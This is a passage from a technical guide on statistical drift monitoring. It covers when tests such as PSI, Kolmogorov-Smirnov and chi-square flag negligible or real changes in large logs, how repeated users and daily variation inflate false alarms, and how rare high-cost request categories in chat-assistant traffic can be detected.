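Schuirmann wrote that the limits should be set by experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!" In drug trials, the common limit was 20 percent of the original drug's average. Input monitoring has no equivalent convention, so someone who knows the consequences of a change has to set the tolerance.

For a bank, that person could be the risk manager. If pd_j is the default probability in risk category j, Potgieter and colleagues show that a change within the tolerance can alter the portfolio's average default probability by at most

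δ × Σ pd_j.

Suppose five categories have default probabilities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 percent, and the tolerance δ lets each category's share change by up to 3 points. The average default probability rises most, by 0.6 points, when the two riskiest categories each gain 3 points and the two safest each lose 3. Multiplying δ by the sum of the probabilities, 30 percent, gives a looser limit of 0.9 points, because it ignores that one category can gain share only if another loses it. The largest possible rise is proportional to δ, so a bank that can accept a rise of 0.5 points should set δ at 2.5 points. This calculation assumes that the default probability within each category stays the same, which monitoring the inputs cannot confirm.

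The operator of a chat assistant could instead set tolerances based on costs. If a programming request costs five times as much to serve as any other and programming is 20 percent of traffic, a budget that allows a 4 percent rise in costs lets programming's share grow by 1.8 percentage points. Other types of request might need much looser limits. The PRS uses a single tolerance for all categories, and Mδ cannot exceed the smallest reference share. When M is 2, one category with 1 percent of traffic would limit δ to half a percentage point for every category. Potgieter and colleagues leave tolerances that vary with cost to later work, but operators can already apply them by using a separate interval for each share.

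If nobody can agree on a tolerance, *Pivotal tests for relevant differences in the second order dynamics* (2020) suggests reporting a confidence interval for the size of the change or testing several tolerances at once. With a million requests in each sample, the interval for the rise in writing is 1.9 to 2.1 points. The people responsible for the assistant then only need to agree on whether a rise of about 2 points is acceptable.

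## Do tests flag negligible changes when there are millions of records?

Significance tests usually flag even negligible changes when a log has millions of records. A test compares the observed difference with the difference that chance would typically produce, and that chance difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. The flag's usefulness depends mostly on whether the two samples should have matched exactly.

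### The smallest significant change

The table shows the smallest observed differences that are significant at the 5 percent level when the reference and current samples are the same size.

| Records in each sample | PSI with ten bins | Change in an even two-way split | Shift in a bell-shaped input (Kolmogorov-Smirnov test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 4.4 points | 0.15 standard deviations |
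| 10,000 | 0.0034 | 1.4 points | 0.05 standard deviations |
| 100,000 | 0.00034 | 0.44 points | 0.015 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000034 | 0.14 points | 0.005 standard deviations |

With n records in each sample, the PSI threshold is 16.9 × 2/n, where 16.9 is the chi-square threshold for ten bins. The threshold for the even split is 1.96 × √(0.5/n). The PSI threshold falls faster as n grows because the index depends on the squares of the changes. With a million records in each sample, the PSI threshold is about 1/3,000 of the usual cut-off of 0.10.

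Ordinary traffic easily changes by more than this. The year's fall in writing requests to ChatGPT averaged about 0.23 percentage points a week. A test comparing a million messages from one week with a million from the next would flag a drop of that size about 95 percent of the time. Few operators would act on a 0.23-point drop, but it adds up to 12 points over a year if it continues every week, so an operator who dismisses each weekly flag should also compare the current week with a fixed reference.

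### Half a percentage point more men

Du Pisanie and colleagues illustrate the problem with samples of 100,000 customers each, between which the share of men rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. Banks have logs this large. A typical South African bank can score more than 10,000 applicants a month for one new product, and a department that calculates loan loss provisions may rescore millions of customers.

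The standard error of the rise is 0.158 points if the reference share is exact, as they assume, and 0.224 points if it also varies by chance. The larger standard error gives a p-value of about 2.5 percent, rather than the 0.15 percent they report. Their argument works better with a million customers in each sample, because the same rise would then have a p-value of about 1.5 in a trillion.

The PSI for this change is 0.0001, a thousandth of the lower cut-off. The effect on defaults is also small. In the paper's simulated population, men default three times as often as women. If the rates are 15 and 5 percent, raising the share of men by half a percentage point raises the average default rate from 10 to 10.05 percent, which adds 50 expected defaults among 100,000 customers. The number of defaults has a standard deviation of about 95, so the bank would be unlikely to notice the difference.

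### Correct flags for an exact hypothesis

This complaint about tests dates back to at least 1938. Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, quotes the statistician Joseph Berkson, who observed that with some 200,000 observations the chi-square p-value will be smaller than any usual limit. Berkson wrote that if we know the result in advance, "it is no test at all." Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013), in *Too Big to Fail*, surveyed large-sample research on information systems. They found that many papers relied only on a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient to support their hypotheses.

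Berkson's objection rests on the assumption that there is always some change. A test that flags even a tiny change is correct, and when nothing has changed, a properly calculated test keeps its chosen false alarm rate regardless of the number of records.

Data from eBay support this. The company uses a hash function to sort users into 100 equal buckets for its experiments. The function turns each user's identifier into an apparently random number. In *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran Pearson's chi-square test on 306 real cases that they had labelled as sound, each with between half a million and several billion records. The test flagged 10.1 percent of them, and 10.6 percent of 500 cases simulated with even buckets. A test at the 10 percent level should flag about that many, so the size of the real logs did not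 produce extra flags.

### When the shares should match exactly

In an online experiment, or A/B test, a company assigns users at random to the current version of a product or to a new one. If the company planned an even split, a larger imbalance than chance would explain means something has gone wrong. Engineers call this imbalance a sample ratio mismatch.

Detecting a sample ratio mismatch requires the number of users as well as the ratio. Spotify's *What is a Sample Ratio Mismatch?* gives the example of a planned even split that turns out as 51.2 to 48.8 percent, but leaves out the number of users. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 45 percent of the time with 1,000 users, but almost never with 100,000.

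*Taxonomy Of Causes*, a page on Lukas Vermeer's website about mismatched group sizes, describes a bug that gave one group 499 of 1,000 buckets instead of 500. The 49.9 to 50 split has a PSI of about 0.000001, far below any conventional cut-off. A significance test using Microsoft's threshold for such checks, a p-value below 0.0005, would need about 12 million users to have an even chance of flagging it. The bug was mostly harmless because it dropped users at random.

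Other faults remove particular kinds of users and can reverse a result. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes an experiment on the MSN home page that expanded an image carousel from 12 cards to 16. Engagement appeared to fall, but the test also flagged a mismatch. Some users had engaged with the larger carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. After the team fixed the filter, the results showed a significant rise in engagement.

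These faults are common. According to Microsoft, about 6 percent of its experiments had a mismatch, and LinkedIn used to find one in about 10 percent of the experiments it analysed on only a subset of users. If Microsoft counted its cases at the 0.0005 threshold, chance would explain fewer than one in a hundred of them. Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says these were the only two companies known to have published figures, and both had already spent years fixing the causes. The rate at other companies could therefore be higher.

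The eBay team also caught a fault this way soon after they began checking the buckets. The monitor flagged an experiment in which users from unassigned buckets appeared in the test and control groups at a rate of about 0.3 percent. A tracking program had recorded the wrong user identifiers, which could have corrupted several experiments at once.

For this check, Nie and colleagues use the PSI with a threshold based on sample size. The reference shares are exact by design, but their first version used the formula for two equal samples, which doubles the threshold. This version gave no false alarms in the real or simulated cases described above and caught all 100 simulated faults, in which up to five buckets gained an average of about 0.09 points each. A chi-square test at a much stricter significance level would have done about as well, since faults of that size are far larger than chance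 would produce in a sample of three million.

### A tolerance for small mismatches

Nie and colleagues use a different rule to compare the numbers of users in the test and control groups. Tracking delays and fluctuating traffic make small differences between these numbers normal, and according to their paper, deviations of 0.1 percent are very common with millions of users. They therefore set a tolerance of one percentage point for an even split and use a sequential test they designed for repeated checks as data arrive.

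They compared this test with a chi-square test at the 1 percent significance level, checking 519 long-running experiments day by day. They counted a mismatch as real if the two groups' sizes differed by more than 1 percent.

| | Chi-square test | Sequential test with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for mismatches above 1 percent | 285 | 282 |
| Flags for smaller differences | 719 | 16 |
| Share of all flags that were for mismatches above 1 percent | 28% | 95% |

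The tolerance removed almost all the unwanted flags and barely reduced detections. Both tests missed about half of the larger mismatches, probably in large part because the 1 percent rule also counts chance differences in small samples as mismatches.

At the 1 percent level, chance would account for only about 145 of the 719 unwanted flags. Most of the rest were probably real differences that eBay considered too small to matter. The labels reflect that judgment, so the comparison does not rule out that some of the 719 flags came from a fault. The effective tolerance is also stricter than the stated one. In a large sample, the formula flags any share more than half a percentage point from 50 percent, because it compares how well a one-point mismatch and a perfect match fit the data.

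The operator of a chat assistant can check a new logging program by sending a random half of the traffic through it. Suppose the program drops 1 percent of programming requests, or 2,000 per million requests overall, so their share of the log falls from 20 to 19.84 percent. With a million requests in each half, the p-value for that difference is about 0.5 percent, while the PSI is only 0.000016. A significance test can therefore detect the loss. A comparison with last month's traffic would be much less useful, because a change in what users want could easily be larger than the loss.

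### Stricter levels and rescaled p-values

Some statisticians recommend a stricter significance level for larger samples. Spanos gives a typical schedule, starting at 0.05 for 100 observations and reaching 0.00000001 for 200,000. With 200,000 records on each side, using the stricter level instead of 0.05 raises the smallest significant change in an even split from 0.31 to 0.91 percentage points. But if the operator keeps that stricter level as the log grows to a million records on each side, the smallest significant change falls to 0.41 points.

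An operator who wanted to ignore changes of up to 2 points in samples of a million would need a significance level with about 175 zeros after the decimal point. The only sensible way to choose that level is to start from the 2 points, so the operator might as well set a 2-point tolerance directly.

In 1982, the statistician I. J. Good proposed rescaling p-values to a standard sample of 100 by multiplying them by √(n/100) and capping the result at 0.5. In the gender example, the multiplier is about 32, so the p-value of 2.5 percent rises to the cap and the test no longer flags the change. With a million customers in each sample, the multiplier is 100, which makes no practical difference to a p-value of 1.5 in a trillion. The multiplier grows with the square root of the sample size, while the p-value of a real change falls roughly exponentially as the sample grows.

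Spanos considers such rules ad hoc and prefers to report the largest change that the data support with a stated probability, such as 80 percent. In the gender example, this is a rise of at least 0.31 points with 100,000 customers in each sample and at least 0.44 points with a million. For a simple comparison of shares, the method gives the same answer as a one-sided confidence limit. Reporting this figure prevents people from mistaking a tiny p-value for a large change, but the operator must still decide whether 0.44 points matters.

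One of Spanos's examples exaggerates the effect of sample size. A study of 24.7 million records estimated an effect of 0.004 with a standard error of 0.002. Spanos finds that the data support an effect of almost zero and attributes this to the large sample. But the calculation requires a probability of 97.7 percent, and at that level any estimate two standard errors from zero gives that result, whatever the sample size. At 80 percent, the data would support an effect of at least 0.0023.

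### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if the shares have changed, averaged over the possible changes, with how probable they are if nothing has changed. Lindon and Malek (2020) use one in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* to check for sample ratio mismatches as users arrive. If the operator raises a flag only when the factor reaches 20, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5 percent however often the operator checks, whereas ordinary tests don't guarantee such a limit under repeated checks.

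The Bayes factor is also less likely than the p-value to flag small changes in large samples. Suppose the bank knows that the reference share of men is exactly 50 percent and assumes that, if the share has changed, every new value is equally likely. With 50.5 percent men among 100,000 current customers, the Bayes factor is about 0.6, which slightly favours no change, although the p-value with an exact reference is about 0.15 percent. The statistician Dennis Lindley pointed out this kind of conflict in 1957.

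Using the Bayes factor only delays the flag. If the observed share stays at 50.5 percent, an ordinary test at the 5 percent level flags it at about 38,000 customers, and the Bayes factor reaches 20 at about 176,000. At a million, the factor is more than 6 × 10^18. Lindon and Malek prove that the factor grows this way for any real change, because its logarithm divided by the number of records approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and expected shares, which is positive whenever they differ. This helps detect a broken experiment, but it doesn't help an operator who wants to ignore a change of half a percentage point.

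### Testing a subsample

Evidently AI suggests running the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a sample of a large dataset, which reduces the number of flags. If the operator samples 1,000 of the million records on each side of a comparison, the smallest significant change in a 50/50 split rises from 0.14 to 4.4 percentage points. The operator has in effect chosen a cut-off of 4.4 points, usually without stating it or asking whether it suits the model.

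A test on a subsample is also an unreliable cut-off. It would flag a true change of 2 points in about one subsample in seven, a change of 4.4 points in about half, and a change of about 6.3 points in 80 percent. Two analysts who drew different subsamples from the same log could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

Evidently AI also mentions choosing the sample size by power analysis, which at least requires the operator to decide how large a change is worth detecting. To catch a 2-point change 90 percent of the time, the operator needs about 13,100 records on each side. But that test would also flag a 1-point change more than a third of the time. With all million records on each side, the operator could flag only changes above 1.5 points and tell the two apart almost every time. Subsampling makes more sense when each record takes a lot of work to process, for example because a person has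 to label it.

Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, used many small subsamples to avoid what they call the vanishing p-value problem. They trained three image classifiers on handwritten digits and recorded the output of each node, or internal unit, for 10,000 reference images and 10,000 test images. They split each node's outputs into 20 random subsets of 500, sorted each subset into 30 bins and ran a chi-square test on it at the 1 percent level. A node passed if more than half of its tests found no drift.

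Inverting the colours of the test images reduced accuracy from about 90 percent to between 5 and 11 percent, and fewer than 1 percent of nodes passed. But on the unaltered test images, only 60 to 77 percent of nodes passed, depending on the network. If the outputs had the same distribution as in the reference, practically every node would pass a correctly calculated test at the 1 percent level.

The formula is a likely cause, because Ayers and colleagues treat each reference subset of 500 as exact, which doubles the statistic. With 30 well-filled bins, the doubling alone would produce a false alarm in about two-thirds of tests. Many nodes probably passed anyway because their outputs fell into only a few bins. The pass rate still fell along with accuracy as the researchers added noise to the images, so it may work as a rough warning if the operator compares it with its normal level. This result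 does not show that small subsets solve the problem of large samples.

### A vendor's comparison of five measures

Evidently AI's experiment with three shifted inputs also tested how five drift measures respond to sample size. For this part, the engineers raised every current value by about 0.5 percent of the input's mean. They drew samples of 1,000 to a million records and repeated each comparison a hundred times.

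The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged this small shift once the samples exceeded about 100,000 records. The PSI and the Kullback-Leibler divergence did not flag it at any sample size, and the Jensen-Shannon distance also responded little. The normalised Wasserstein distance was too high in small samples and stabilised above 100,000 records.

Evidently AI's engineers had shifted the data in all these comparisons, so every flag from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was correct, although the company concludes that the test is often too sensitive for large datasets. The other measures raised no flags because their cut-off of 0.1 was far above the values that such a shift produces. With a cut-off of 0.0001, the PSI would have flagged very small changes too. The experiment shows how the default settings behave, which is useful to someone choosing a tool, but it did not measure harm, so it cannot show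 which flags were worth raising.

The same settings missed some large changes. When the engineers shifted a fifth of the records in samples of 100,000, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected shifts of 5 percent or more. The PSI had a chance of detecting the change only when the values in that fifth roughly doubled. An operator who wants fewer flags for negligible changes should therefore check which larger changes the new setting would miss.

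### Deciding for a particular log

To find out why a test flags so much, an operator can first split the records from one stable period into two halves at random, and repeat this many times. A test at the 5 percent level should flag about 5 percent of the splits. If it flags 30 percent, the formula or the software is wrong, and a tolerance would only hide the error.

If the test passes, the operator can use it to compare successive periods in which nobody found a problem. If it flags nearly all of these comparisons, the inputs normally vary by more than the test allows for, although some flags may arise because records from the same user are not independent. The sizes of the differences between these periods show how much change is ordinary for that log.

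The operator also needs a record of each flag that includes the size of the change and whether anyone had to fix something. If nearly all the changes that required a fix were above 1 point and nearly all the others were below it, a tolerance of about 1 point would remove most of the unwanted flags and miss few of the changes that need a fix. If the two groups overlap heavily, no cut-off based on size will separate them, and the operator will have to look at which inputs changed and how the model uses them.

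## Do logged interactions behave like independent samples?

A standard significance test treats every record as a separate random draw, but logged interactions are rarely independent. A programmer who asks a chat assistant about a bug may send thirty more requests about it the same afternoon, and the test counts these as 31 independent observations even though they all come from one person working on one problem. The test then underestimates how much the share of requests in each category varies by chance, so its p-values are too small. Some of the resulting flags mark real but negligible changes, while others are false alarms caused by chance variation.

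### The design effect

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. They correct for it with the design effect,

1 + (k − 1) × ρ,

where k is the number of records per user and ρ is the within-user correlation. The correlation is 0 if one user's requests are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if each user always sends the same type. The design effect is the factor by which the variance of a share increases. Dividing the number of records by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would be equally informative.

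Suppose that 10 million interactions come from 200,000 users who send 50 each, and that interactions from the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, so the log is equivalent to about 930,000 independent interactions, and the true standard error is 3.3 times the one calculated by assuming independence. A test at the 5 percent level flags differences above 1.96 calculated standard errors, which is only about 0.6 true standard errors. If the reference and current samples both have this structure and contain different users, the test flags a difference about 55 percent of the time when there is no drift.

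| Within-user correlation | Effective sample size | False alarms at a nominal 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000,000 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 6,700,000 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 2,900,000 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 930,000 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 390,000 | 70% |

These rates are for the share of a single category. A chi-square test on four request types, each with a correlation of 0.2, would raise false alarms about 87 percent of the time.

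More requests from the same users add little information. With 200,000 users and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed one million, however many requests they send. Uneven use reduces it further, because k should then be averaged over requests rather than users. If half the users send 10 requests each and the other half send 90, the average over users is 50, but the average over requests is 82, which raises the false alarm rate to about 64 percent.

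The calculation overestimates the false alarm rate when the same users appear in both samples. If each user has fixed habits and sends requests at random moments at a steady average rate, both periods draw from the same mixture of people, and the standard test is correct. Repeated requests cause false alarms when the users differ between periods, or when one person's requests come in bursts, such as during a week spent on a programming project. A chat assistant with loyal users may have a much lower false alarm rate than the one in the table. Most loan applicants appear only once, so k is close to 1 for a bank, and repeated requests cause few extra false alarms.

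### Evidence from A/A tests

Companies that run online experiments can measure the problem directly with an A/A test. They split users at random into two groups and give both the same treatment, so every significant difference is a false alarm.

Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, used Facebook's records of clicks on advertisements, search results and news items. They divided users into 100 random segments, compared the segments in pairs and repeated the division ten times, for 500 comparisons per dataset. With two weeks of search data, they found a significant difference in nearly half of the comparisons when they treated every record as independent, but the rate was close to the intended 5 percent when they treated each user as a unit.

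A false alarm rate of 50 percent means the true standard error was about 2.9 times the calculated one. The average search record came from a user with 35.5 records. If that figure covers the same two weeks, the within-user correlation was about 0.2, as in the example above. The same arithmetic applies to the share of requests about programming because that share, like the click rates in the study, is an average of yes-or-no values.

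Other companies' data vary widely. *Measuring e-Commerce Metric Changes in Online Experiments* (Liu and McCoy, 2022) compares the calculated standard error of the average selling price with one that treats each customer as a unit. The last column below converts the paper's ratios into false alarm rates.

| Data | True standard error relative to calculated | False alarms at a nominal 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
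| Olist, a Brazilian marketplace | 1.06 to 1.10 times | 6 to 8% |
| ASOS, a fashion retailer | 3.5 times | 58% |
| UCI Online Retail II, a public dataset | 64 to 88 times | 98% |

Only 3.2 percent of Olist's transactions came from returning customers, while many customers in the UCI data bought tens or hundreds of the same product. Liu and McCoy also found that the true standard error sometimes stopped falling, or even rose, as transactions accumulated, so collecting data for longer may not make a comparison more precise.

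Skewed data, such as spending totals dominated by a few large orders, can also cause excess false alarms, as repeated users do. *Beyond Normality* (2025) cites A/A tests by Kohavi and Longbotham in which the false alarm rate reached 30 percent instead of 5, and attributes such results partly to skew. Skew is a smaller problem for the shares of common categories in a large log.

### Correcting for repeated users

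The remedy for repeated users is well established. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) and *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) both recommend the delta method, which computes the variance from totals for each user. If user i sends N_i requests, of which S_i are about programming, and p is programming's share of all N requests, the standard error of p is approximately

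√( Σ (S_i − p × N_i)² ) / N,

where the sum runs over users. A heavy user with unusual habits adds a lot to the sum, as they should. If the same users appear in both samples, the operator can divide each user's term by that sample's total, subtract one period's result from the other's and then square the difference. This accounts for stable habits that cancel out.

Bakshy and Eckles used a bootstrap instead. They gave each user a random weight, recalculated the difference between the groups, and repeated this 500 times to see how much it varied. ASOS uses the same method in its experiments. An operator could also keep one random request per user and run an ordinary test. This is valid if no user appears in both samples, but it discards most of the log and gives occasional users as much weight as heavy ones.

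Treating users as units does not account for causes that many users share, such as a news story that prompts thousands of people to ask the same question on the same day. In a simulation where a treatment affected some advertisements more than others, Bakshy and Eckles found that a 95 percent interval based on users contained the true value only 87.5 percent of the time. Allowing for shared items as well as users fixed this, but the method can be very conservative. At ASOS it raised the estimated standard error from 3.5 to 18 times the calculated one, which Liu and McCoy considered too large to be practical.

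To detect the effect of repeated users, the operator has to split a stable period's records so that all of a user's requests fall in the same half. The check recommended earlier for finding errors in a formula, which splits the records at random, does not reveal this effect. It scatters each user's requests over both halves, so a test that ignores users will still flag about 5 percent of the splits.

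### Days that differ

Days also vary by more than chance would explain. Suppose the share of writing requests has a stable long-run average but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. An operator with a million requests a day compares one week with the next. The difference between the two weekly averages has a standard deviation of about 0.27 points, but the standard formula gives 0.026. At the 5 percent level, the test would flag about 85 percent of such comparisons. More requests per day would not help, because the comparison would still contain only 14 days.

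If the operator cares about the long-run mix, which has not changed, these flags are false alarms. They are correct if the operator cares about that week's mix, but the changes they flag are negligible. Either way, the operator needs to know how much one ordinary week differs from another, and can't learn this from the number of requests.

The example treats the days as independent, but unusual days often follow one another. *Let Them Peek* (2026) reports that metrics on experiment platforms are strongly correlated from one day to the next, which violates an assumption of the usual methods for repeated checks. A week of correlated days contains less information than seven independent ones. Regular patterns such as weekends are easier to handle, because the operator can compare Saturdays with Saturdays.

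Simulations that draw "days" at random from one dataset leave all of this out. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports such a simulation on a public dataset of personal income, in which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30 on average. Real days are not random draws from a single pool, so an operator should not expect such a low rate in production.

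### The Trendyol study

Pullu and colleagues compared five drift tests in Trendyol's benchmark. They divided a table of 137.5 million rows into 50 windows of about 2.75 million each and tested every window against a fixed reference. They used ten numerical columns and an artificial yes-or-no label.

To create drift, they changed the rule for the label. At first, a row was positive if a product collection had any visual similarity to a given product, which was true of 22 percent of rows. From the thirtieth window onwards, some rows switched to a rule based on textual similarity, which was true of 45 percent. The switch was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. Each type had a strong version that changed 5 to 10 percent of all labels and a weak one that changed 0.3 to 0.6 percent, making eight scenarios. The input columns stayed the same, so the tests could detect the drift only because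 the label was among the columns tested.

| Test | Current rows used per window | Drifted windows flagged | Undrifted windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, feature by feature | 20,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on random combinations of features | 20,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Exact kernel test | 3,000 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 2.75 million | 48.2% | 10.0% |
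| Approximate kernel test | 2.75 million | 40.2% | 3.2% |

The feature-by-feature test flagged every window, with or without drift. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to unequal sampling and two identifier columns, which have about 5.9 million and 183,000 distinct values. The test compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each window. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the identifiers in these blocks was about 0.20 whether or not there was drift, while drift in the label produced a distance of only about 0.06.

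Sample size was not the cause, because a gap of 0.20 would be significant with only about 150 rows in each sample, even after a correction for testing 11 columns. It is unclear whether the identifiers or the sampling contributed more, because Pullu and colleagues left the experiment that would separate their effects to later work. An operator can avoid both problems by excluding identifiers and choosing rows at random in the same way for both samples.

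The approximate kernel test did best. It converts each row into 200 numbers using random wave functions, averages them over each sample and measures the squared distance between the averages. It can therefore detect changes in how columns relate to each other, which testing each column separately misses. Pullu and colleagues set its threshold at 0.003, just above the 99th percentile of its values in the 29 undrifted windows of one scenario. With that threshold, it flagged 80.4 percent of the drifted windows in the strong scenarios, from 71 percent for gradual and incremental drift to 95 percent for sudden drift. It flagged no drifted windows in the weak scenarios.

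The false positive rate of 3.2 percent is less informative than it looks. It matches one flagged window per scenario, and the test's value spiked in window 25 every time. Pullu and colleagues found that the collections in this window were 19 percent larger than in the reference and their similarity scores 11 to 13 percent lower, so the flag was correct even though nobody had added drift there. They had also used this window to set the threshold, and it had a large effect on the result. Based on the published averages, the other 28 windows had a mean value of about 0.00006, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold. A lower threshold might still have missed the weak drift, which barely moved the statistic.

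The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the distance between the samples over many random directions. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, it flagged 10 percent of windows without drift at Trendyol, but 50 to 100 percent of comparisons without drift on standard image datasets. A fixed distance threshold can therefore fail as badly as a p-value when an operator applies it to different data.

### Meta's daily summaries

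Meta had already found that replacing tests with distances did not stop unwanted alerts. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for deciding whether a day's data was fit for retraining a model. A longer version, *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), identifies the company as Meta and the models as Instagram's. Engineers there had tried an alert for any feature whose share of non-missing values fell by more than 30 percent, but it fired so often that they silenced it. Alerts based on large distances between distributions also fired too often, as did the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

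The researchers blamed many of these alerts on expected patterns such as weekends and holidays, which a comparison with yesterday or with one pooled reference treats as drift. They instead summarised each day separately. For every feature they recorded six statistics, including its mean, its share of non-missing values and its distance from the previous day's distribution. They expressed each statistic as

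(today's value − average of the past seven days) / standard deviation over those days.

They then averaged these scores over groups of correlated features and compared the result with the most similar past days. They raised an alert only if today was unusually far from all of those days. Without the grouping, one fault could trigger hundreds of alerts. In one incident, most of a model's more than 10,000 features had at least one unusual statistic, but the most unusual group contained many audio features, which pointed engineers to a sound-related bug.

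The case study covered two datasets from the summer of 2022, each with one month of data and at least 20,000 features. The researchers set each method to catch 90 percent of the bad days and measured its precision, the share of alerts that were for bad days. The new system's precision was 2.9 times that of an existing method on one dataset and 1.3 times on the other, an average of 2.1. Because the existing method also compared daily summaries, the gain comes from the new scaling and grouping and does not measure the benefit of comparing separate days.

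Shankar and colleagues counted a day as bad if the model's performance fell or users clicked much less. Their false positives therefore include real changes in the data that did no harm. Depending on how strictly they defined a failure, 17 to 33 percent of days were bad in the first dataset and 44 to 59 percent in the second. At the first dataset's rates, a month contains only about five to ten bad days, so the improvement is uncertain.

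### Thresholds from past windows

Both companies judged a new window by how much earlier windows had varied. An operator can do this with any measure, including the PSI. The operator computes the distance between the reference and each of n past windows in which nobody found a problem, then flags a new window if its distance is larger than all n past distances. If the new window comes from the same stable pattern, the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). This rule needs no assumption about how many requests each user sends, because the past distances already include the effects of repeated users and ordinary differences between days.

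Setting a threshold from past windows requires a long history. With 29 past windows, as at Trendyol, the false alarm rate cannot go below 3.3 percent unless the operator sets the threshold above every score observed so far. Reaching 1 percent takes 99 windows, or more than three months of daily data, and reaching 0.1 percent takes almost three years. A scale based on only seven days, like Meta's, is also unreliable. Even if daily values are independent and normally distributed, a score beyond 3 occurs about 3 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent with a very long history. With 20,000 features, that produces about 600 such scores a day. Shankar and colleagues found that alerts from their system were close to random in the first week.

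The past windows used to set a threshold also have to be free of drift. If an operator set thresholds during the long fall in ChatGPT's writing requests by comparing each month with the one before, they would treat the fall as normal. Comparing each month with a fixed reference would reveal the fall, but the threshold would still have to come from a period before it began. A single odd window can also raise the threshold for later windows, as window 25 probably did at Trendyol.

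Differences between Trendyol's windows also do not show how much one day differs from another, because the engineers ordered the rows by a scrambled version of the collection identifier rather than by date. A threshold learned from these windows might be too low for daily monitoring.

An operator with enough history can also model the dependence between successive periods. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) does this for network traffic. It sets its thresholds by simulating from a model of normal traffic, so their accuracy depends on the accuracy of that model. Its method found more changes than one that first removed the correlation from the data, with similar or shorter delays.

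### What would settle the matter

An operator could find out how far a log departs from independence by running the test on random splits of users, as well as on the random splits of records and successive stable periods recommended earlier. Suppose the test flags 5 percent of the record splits, 30 percent of the user splits and 80 percent of the comparisons between stable weeks. Correcting for users would then solve only part of the problem, and the operator would also need a threshold based on past weeks.

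The user splits are easy to repeat, but a precise estimate requires many of them. Karhadkar, Klys and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Evaluating Variance Estimates with Relative Efficiency* that estimating a 10 percent false alarm rate to within one percentage point, with 90 percent confidence, takes about 2,500 A/A tests. A year has only about 50 weekly comparisons, which would give a margin of about seven points even if they were independent. A good estimate of the effect of time would therefore require several operators to pool results from stable periods.

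They would also need to add changes of known size to real logs, ordered by date, and count how many each method catches, because a threshold high enough to stop the false alarms may also miss the changes that matter. The changes should include shifts in the inputs themselves, which Trendyol's benchmark left unaltered. They should also cover a range of sizes between the benchmark's weak drift, which the best test missed completely, and its strong drift, which that test usually caught.

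## Can a small overall shift hide a change that matters?

A small overall shift can hide a change that matters, because some rare requests matter far more than common ones. A change exceeds a cut-off on a whole distribution only if it affects a large share of the records. This objection applies to the PSI, Cohen's w and the overlap, and to a tolerance that allows every category the same number of percentage points.

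### One request in ten thousand

Suppose the operator of a chat assistant gives a dangerous type of request its own bin, and that type's share of traffic rises from 0.01 to 0.02 percent. A log of 10 million interactions then holds 2,000 such requests instead of 1,000. If all other requests share a second bin, the measures have the following values.

| Measure | Value | A cut-off in use |
|---|---|---|
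| PSI | 0.00007 | 0.10 |
| Cohen's w | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| Largest change in any share | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| Largest relative change | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Only the relative change exceeds its cut-off. The dangerous type would have to grow about 190-fold, to 1.9 percent of traffic, for the PSI to reach 0.10.

A significance test also detects the change. With a million records on each side, the counts are 100 and 200. The standard error of their difference is √300, or about 17, so the difference is 5.8 standard errors and the p-value is less than one in 100 million. This sensitivity is a nuisance for common requests but useful for rare ones like these.

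However, the operator has to test the dangerous category separately. A single chi-square test across all 300 categories would flag this change less than 40 percent of the time, because it also adds up the chance differences in the other 299. Separate tests on all 300, with a Bonferroni correction, would flag it about 98 percent of the time.

Whether the change matters depends on what a request of each type can cost. If c_j is the expected cost of a request of type j, the average cost per request changes by

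Σ (p_j − q_j) × c_j.

The PSI doesn't account for how much harm each type of request does. In the earlier example, the share of writing requests rose by 2 percentage points, 200 times as much as the share of the dangerous type does here. The dangerous type's rise is therefore more serious if each such request does more than 200 times as much harm as a writing request.

Detecting a change in a rare category requires a large log. According to OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*, the company bases its published usage series on 100,000 messages a month. A category with a 0.01 percent share would have about ten messages in that sample, and a rise to 20 would not be significant at the 5 percent level. An operator needs about 315,000 records in each of the two samples being compared to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that doubling.

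### Rare categories in real logs

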